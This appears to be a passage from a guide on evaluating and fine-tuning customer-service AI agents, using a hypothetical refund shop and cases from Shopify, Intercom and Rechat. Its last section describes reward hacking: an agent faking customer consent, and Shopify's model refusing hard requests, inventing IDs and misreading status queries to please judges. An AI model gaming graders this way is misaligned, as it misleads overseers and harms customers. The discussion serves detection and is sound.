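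None of these surveys, interviews and company accounts is a controlled study of whether suites lead to better products. Teams that build suites may also have more money or better engineers, so such a study would have to compare similar teams with and without suites. The same problem affects Husain's claim, in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, that teams with well-designed tools for reading traces "iterate 10x faster". He has watched many teams at work, but a capable team might build better tools and also work faster for other reasons.

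### When informal testing is enough

Heavy traffic and mistakes that do little harm favour monitoring over a suite, and Chaves gives the same two conditions for relying on users. A guide from AI Engineer (2026) adds a third condition, the users' expertise. A programmer can recognise a bad code suggestion and delete it, so a product that suggests code needs less testing than one that acts for people who can't check its work. Informal testing also makes sense for a prototype, when most changes have large and obvious effects, and for an agent that the team rarely changes.

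Even informal checking requires someone to look at the outputs. In *Walking around the app*, Boykis (2025) considers daily testing of live outputs the minimum for anyone serious about an AI product, and offline testing a luxury for teams with the resources to do it. Informal checks suit an internal tool that drafts meeting notes for the people who attended, because they know what was said and a bad summary wastes only a few minutes of their time.

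The refund agent is a harder case. Its makers don't regularly use it as customers do, its customers can't see the order database, and the shop may never recover a mistaken refund. But the agent handles only 400 chats a day and most of its errors cost little, so on these figures catching regressions isn't enough to justify spending $4,000 a month. The shop could start by reading chats regularly, adding a few checks in code, and writing tasks for the failures it can't accept. If it changed the agent 40 times a month, or let it issue refunds of $1,000, the larger suite would be much easier to justify.

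## How does a suite inform the decision to fine-tune?

If the refund agent still fails some tasks after the shop revises its prompt and tools, someone will probably suggest fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked examples, while reinforcement fine-tuning rewards it according to a grader's scores. Without a suite, the shop can't tell whether it needs either kind of training or whether the training helped.

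The fair comparison for a tuned model is the untuned model running its best prompt. If both models use the same new prompt and the tuned one scores 91% while the untuned one scores 90%, training has added only one point, which could be chance. Microsoft (2026), which sells fine-tuning through its cloud service, advises customers to measure a baseline on 10 to 100 examples and find the best prompt they can before training.

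### The order of questions

The shop could work through these questions and stop as soon as it finds a satisfactory fix:

1. Is the failure real? The shop reruns the failing tasks and reads the traces, in case a grader is wrong or the failures were chance.
2. Where is the fault? The shop tries clearer instructions, supplies any missing information and corrects the tools. If nothing helps, the model is the likeliest cause.
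3. Does a better prompt, a different workflow or a stronger hosted model reach the pass rate the shop needs?
4. If only a slow or expensive model reaches it, could a smaller one do so after tuning?
5. Would the tuned model be worth the cost of training it, running it and eventually replacing it?

The second question ruled out training as a fix for the miscounted deadlines. A change to `get_order` fixed most of them, so training would have wasted money.

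Now suppose the shop wants its agent to answer the phone, where a reply has to begin within a second. The current model passes 94% of trials but takes 2.5 seconds. A smaller model takes 0.6 seconds and passes 81%, even with its own carefully written prompt and all the information it needs. Fine-tuning is worth trying here because the current model's score shows the tasks are solvable, and the remaining gap seems to come from the smaller model itself.

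Other results would lead to different decisions:

| What the shop finds | Should it consider tuning? |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know about the holiday offer | No. It needs the document, and the offer will change again |
| A newer hosted model passes, at a price the shop can afford | No. Switching is easier |
| Employees disagree about the right answer | Not yet. They have no consistent examples to train on |
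| Every affordable model breaks the same stable rule, however the prompt explains it | Yes |
| A small model nearly meets the standard and would save a lot of money | Yes, if the saving covers the work |

The first row follows advice from Husain, who considers fine-tuning best for syntax, style and rules, and retrieval better for up-to-date facts.

### How often teams tune

The interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest why 14 of the 20 teams did not fine-tune their models. Two teams said existing models already met their needs. Teams also described fine-tuning as a lot of work and brittle, because a new version of the underlying model meant paying to train again.

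Five teams used supervised fine-tuning. Two did so consistently, because knowledge of a particular business improved the results, and three only for large clients that had enough data to justify the cost. Four of the five used off-the-shelf models alongside the tuned ones. Only one agent, built for scientific discovery, used models trained by reinforcement learning.

Strict limits on response time seem to affect whether teams fine-tune. Of the four cases with such limits, three used tuned models, and the fourth combined a proprietary model with techniques such as caching. Four cases are too few for a general rule, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. Teams also explained in the interviews why they avoided tuning, but their answers don't show whether their agents would have been better with it.

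### Three companies that tuned

Rechat fine-tuned its AI assistant, Lucy, only after building its evaluation suite, and the tuning fixed many failures that prompts alone could not. Husain reported this in March 2024 but gave no scores for the tuned model. Hosted models have improved a lot since then, so the same failures may no longer require training.

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, gives more detail about an agent that turns merchants' requests into automated workflows. The agent originally ran on a frontier model that Shopify didn't control. To replace that model, Shopify took workflows that merchants had built by hand, had a language model invent requests that would lead to them, and trained the open model Qwen3-32B on the pairs. On a suite of 300 handwritten examples, the tuned model did as well as the old agent. Shopify then gave it 1% of live traffic, and merchants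 switched on its workflows at a 35% lower rate.

The suite covered what Shopify expected merchants to ask. Real merchants also wanted to edit existing workflows, set up emails and connect other companies' software, and some only had a question. Shopify sorted the failures by type, found that email workflows accounted for a quarter of them, and added training examples where the model was weakest. It reports closing the gap in two weeks. The tuned model now handles most of the traffic, and Shopify describes it as 2.2 times faster and 68% cheaper.

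Shopify also claims that the model outperforms closed models. But it tracks the model's progress with an LLM judge that also helps select the training data, so the model may partly have learned to produce output that the judge scores highly. Some of the improvement came from having the model write Python instead of Shopify's own workflow format, which raised syntactic correctness by 22 points and semantic correctness by 13 with the same training data. The refund shop could try a similar change on a hosted model before training anything.

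Tuning also made later changes harder. Shopify's training data used the name `flow_app_agent_task_search` for a tool called `task_search` in production, and accuracy improved when the names matched. Whenever the product team edited a tool's description, someone also had to update the training data. Shopify can cope because it retrains every week, in 12-hour runs on two groups of high-end chips.

Fine-tuning would save the refund shop very little. Its 12,000 chats a month cost about $360 in model calls, so a 68% reduction would save $245 a month, about what a programmer costs for two and a half hours. With a hundred times as many chats, it would save $24,500 a month, and fine-tuning would be worth seriously considering.

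Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, is closer to the refund agent. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, the company replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in March 2026 with Apex, a model it had trained itself, and one large customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. That is a comparison with an older model. Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training* gives Intercom's figures for newer ones:

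| Model | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Fin Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

Intercom could probably have gotten part of the improvement by renting a newer model. Its own model beat the best of those by two points, but even newer models have come out since, so a company deciding today would have to repeat the comparison.

A two-point gain can still be valuable at high volume. Fin resolves almost two million problems a week, so that gain would mean roughly 50,000 more each week. At the refund shop, it would mean eight more resolved chats a day. Intercom has a 60-person AI group and believes that nobody could reproduce Apex without Intercom's private evals. It also sells Fin and uses the result to argue that its competitors will need their own models.

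### Who still offers fine-tuning

The shop may not be able to tune the model it already rents. In December 2026 the main options are:

- **OpenAI** is closing its service in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains that organisations that had never fine-tuned lost access on 7 May 2026, and those with no recent use of a tuned model lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. A tuned model keeps working only until OpenAI retires the model underneath it.
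- **Google** made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).
- **Microsoft** offered reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2026, and Microsoft added GPT-5 in May, with restricted access.
- **Amazon** supports its own Nova models and several of Meta's Llama models, as AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists. For reinforcement fine-tuning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* offers Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) adds a dozen open-weight models on a separate service.

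Tessl (2026), a software company's blog, also lists Claude as a model customers can still tune through Amazon. But the only Claude model on Amazon's list is Claude 3 Haiku, which Verint had to replace.

A team that uses a recent Claude or OpenAI model may have to change models to fine-tune. It should then compare the tuned model with its current agent, as in any other migration. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a team that keeps a copy, but the model will fall behind newer ones unless the team trains again.

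### What the shop can reuse

A team that decides to train already has much of what it needs in its suite and its labelled traces. Husain estimates that assembling good data is 99% of the work of fine-tuning. At Rechat, many of Lucy's failures were small mistakes in the final reply, so the team let reviewers correct the reply on screen and used the corrected version for training. The refund shop could do the same with chats in which the agent didn't explain why it refused to use a customer's new card. An employee would only have to add the explanation.

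The shop's labelled sessions are too few to fine-tune on. Only 80 of the 100 were good, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The shop could use its judge to filter a month of live chats instead. If 20% of the 12,000 chats are bad, the strict judge from earlier, which catches 80% of failures and clears 90% of good sessions, would keep 8,640 good chats and 480 bad ones, so about 5% of the training examples would be bad.

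A stricter judge might do better here. If it caught 95% of failures but cleared only half the good chats, it would keep 4,800 good chats and 120 bad ones, and the bad share would fall to 2.4%. In monitoring, an employee would waste hours on its false alarms, but here the shop can discard good chats because it needs only a few hundred. The judge might discard the unusual ones, though, so somebody should check that enough gift returns and handovers remain.

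The shop runs the regression suite unchanged on the tuned model, slice by slice, to see whether training for deadlines has made the model handle consent or explanations worse. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the model can also practise in the copy of the shop's systems, but the copy may need more work. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that has a tool to escalate a problem but none to check whether anyone is available, so it never learns when to escalate.

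### Why training tasks stop being tests

Once the shop has trained on Dana's task, a pass no longer shows that the agent can handle customers like her, because the model may have memorised that the lamp's refund goes to the Mastercard. Suppose the tuned agent passes 99% of trials on the tasks it trained on and 88% on unseen tasks, and the untuned agent passed 86% on the same unseen tasks. The benefit of training is the two-point gain on the unseen tasks.

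With only 100 tasks, the shop can't spare many for training. It would do better to train on live chats and keep the whole suite for testing. It also has to exclude the chats it based its tasks on from training, because a task with a new name but the same rug is still almost the same as the original chat. If it retrains every week on recent chats, as Shopify does, it has to set some aside for testing before each round.

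### When a grader becomes a reward

A judge can be accurate enough for measurement and still fail as a reward, because training pushes the agent toward whatever scores well. Suppose an agent passes 30% of its honest attempts at some difficult tasks. In 1% of attempts, it writes "thanks for confirming" before the customer has agreed, and the consent judge always accepts this. If the suite is used only for measurement, this trick raises the score by less than a percentage point.

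Suppose each round of training makes the agent repeat its behaviours in proportion to their rewards. The trick always earns a reward and an honest attempt earns one 30% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of the trick by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Its share of attempts rises from 1% to 3%, 10%, 27% and then 55%. Real training is more complicated, and honest attempts would improve too, but a rare error can spread this way.

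Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, based on a 2025 talk, describes how Shopify tuned the judges for Sidekick, its assistant for merchants, until they agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.61 versus 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Shopify then used the judges together with syntax checks as rewards for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA's developers used for comparison.

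The model found several ways to score well without doing the job. It explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult requests, and it made up ID numbers. When a merchant asked for customers whose status was enabled, it searched for customers with the tag "enabled" instead of checking the account status. The refund agent could similarly learn to hand every awkward chat to an employee.

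Shopify revised the checks and the judges to recognise these tricks. The accuracy of the syntax checks rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.75. Even with these revisions, reinforcement learning had so far only matched the quality of whole conversations that Shopify had already achieved with supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method.

Microsoft advises customers to read outputs throughout training and to be suspicious if scores rise while the answers get worse. It also recommends rewarding essential steps, such as looking up a record before changing it. The refund shop could base most of the reward on the database and the identity check, which are harder to game than a judge's verdict. After training, employees should grade a random sample of the agent's chats without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge passes 95% of them and the employees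 pass 80%, the model has probably learned to satisfy the judge rather than the customers.
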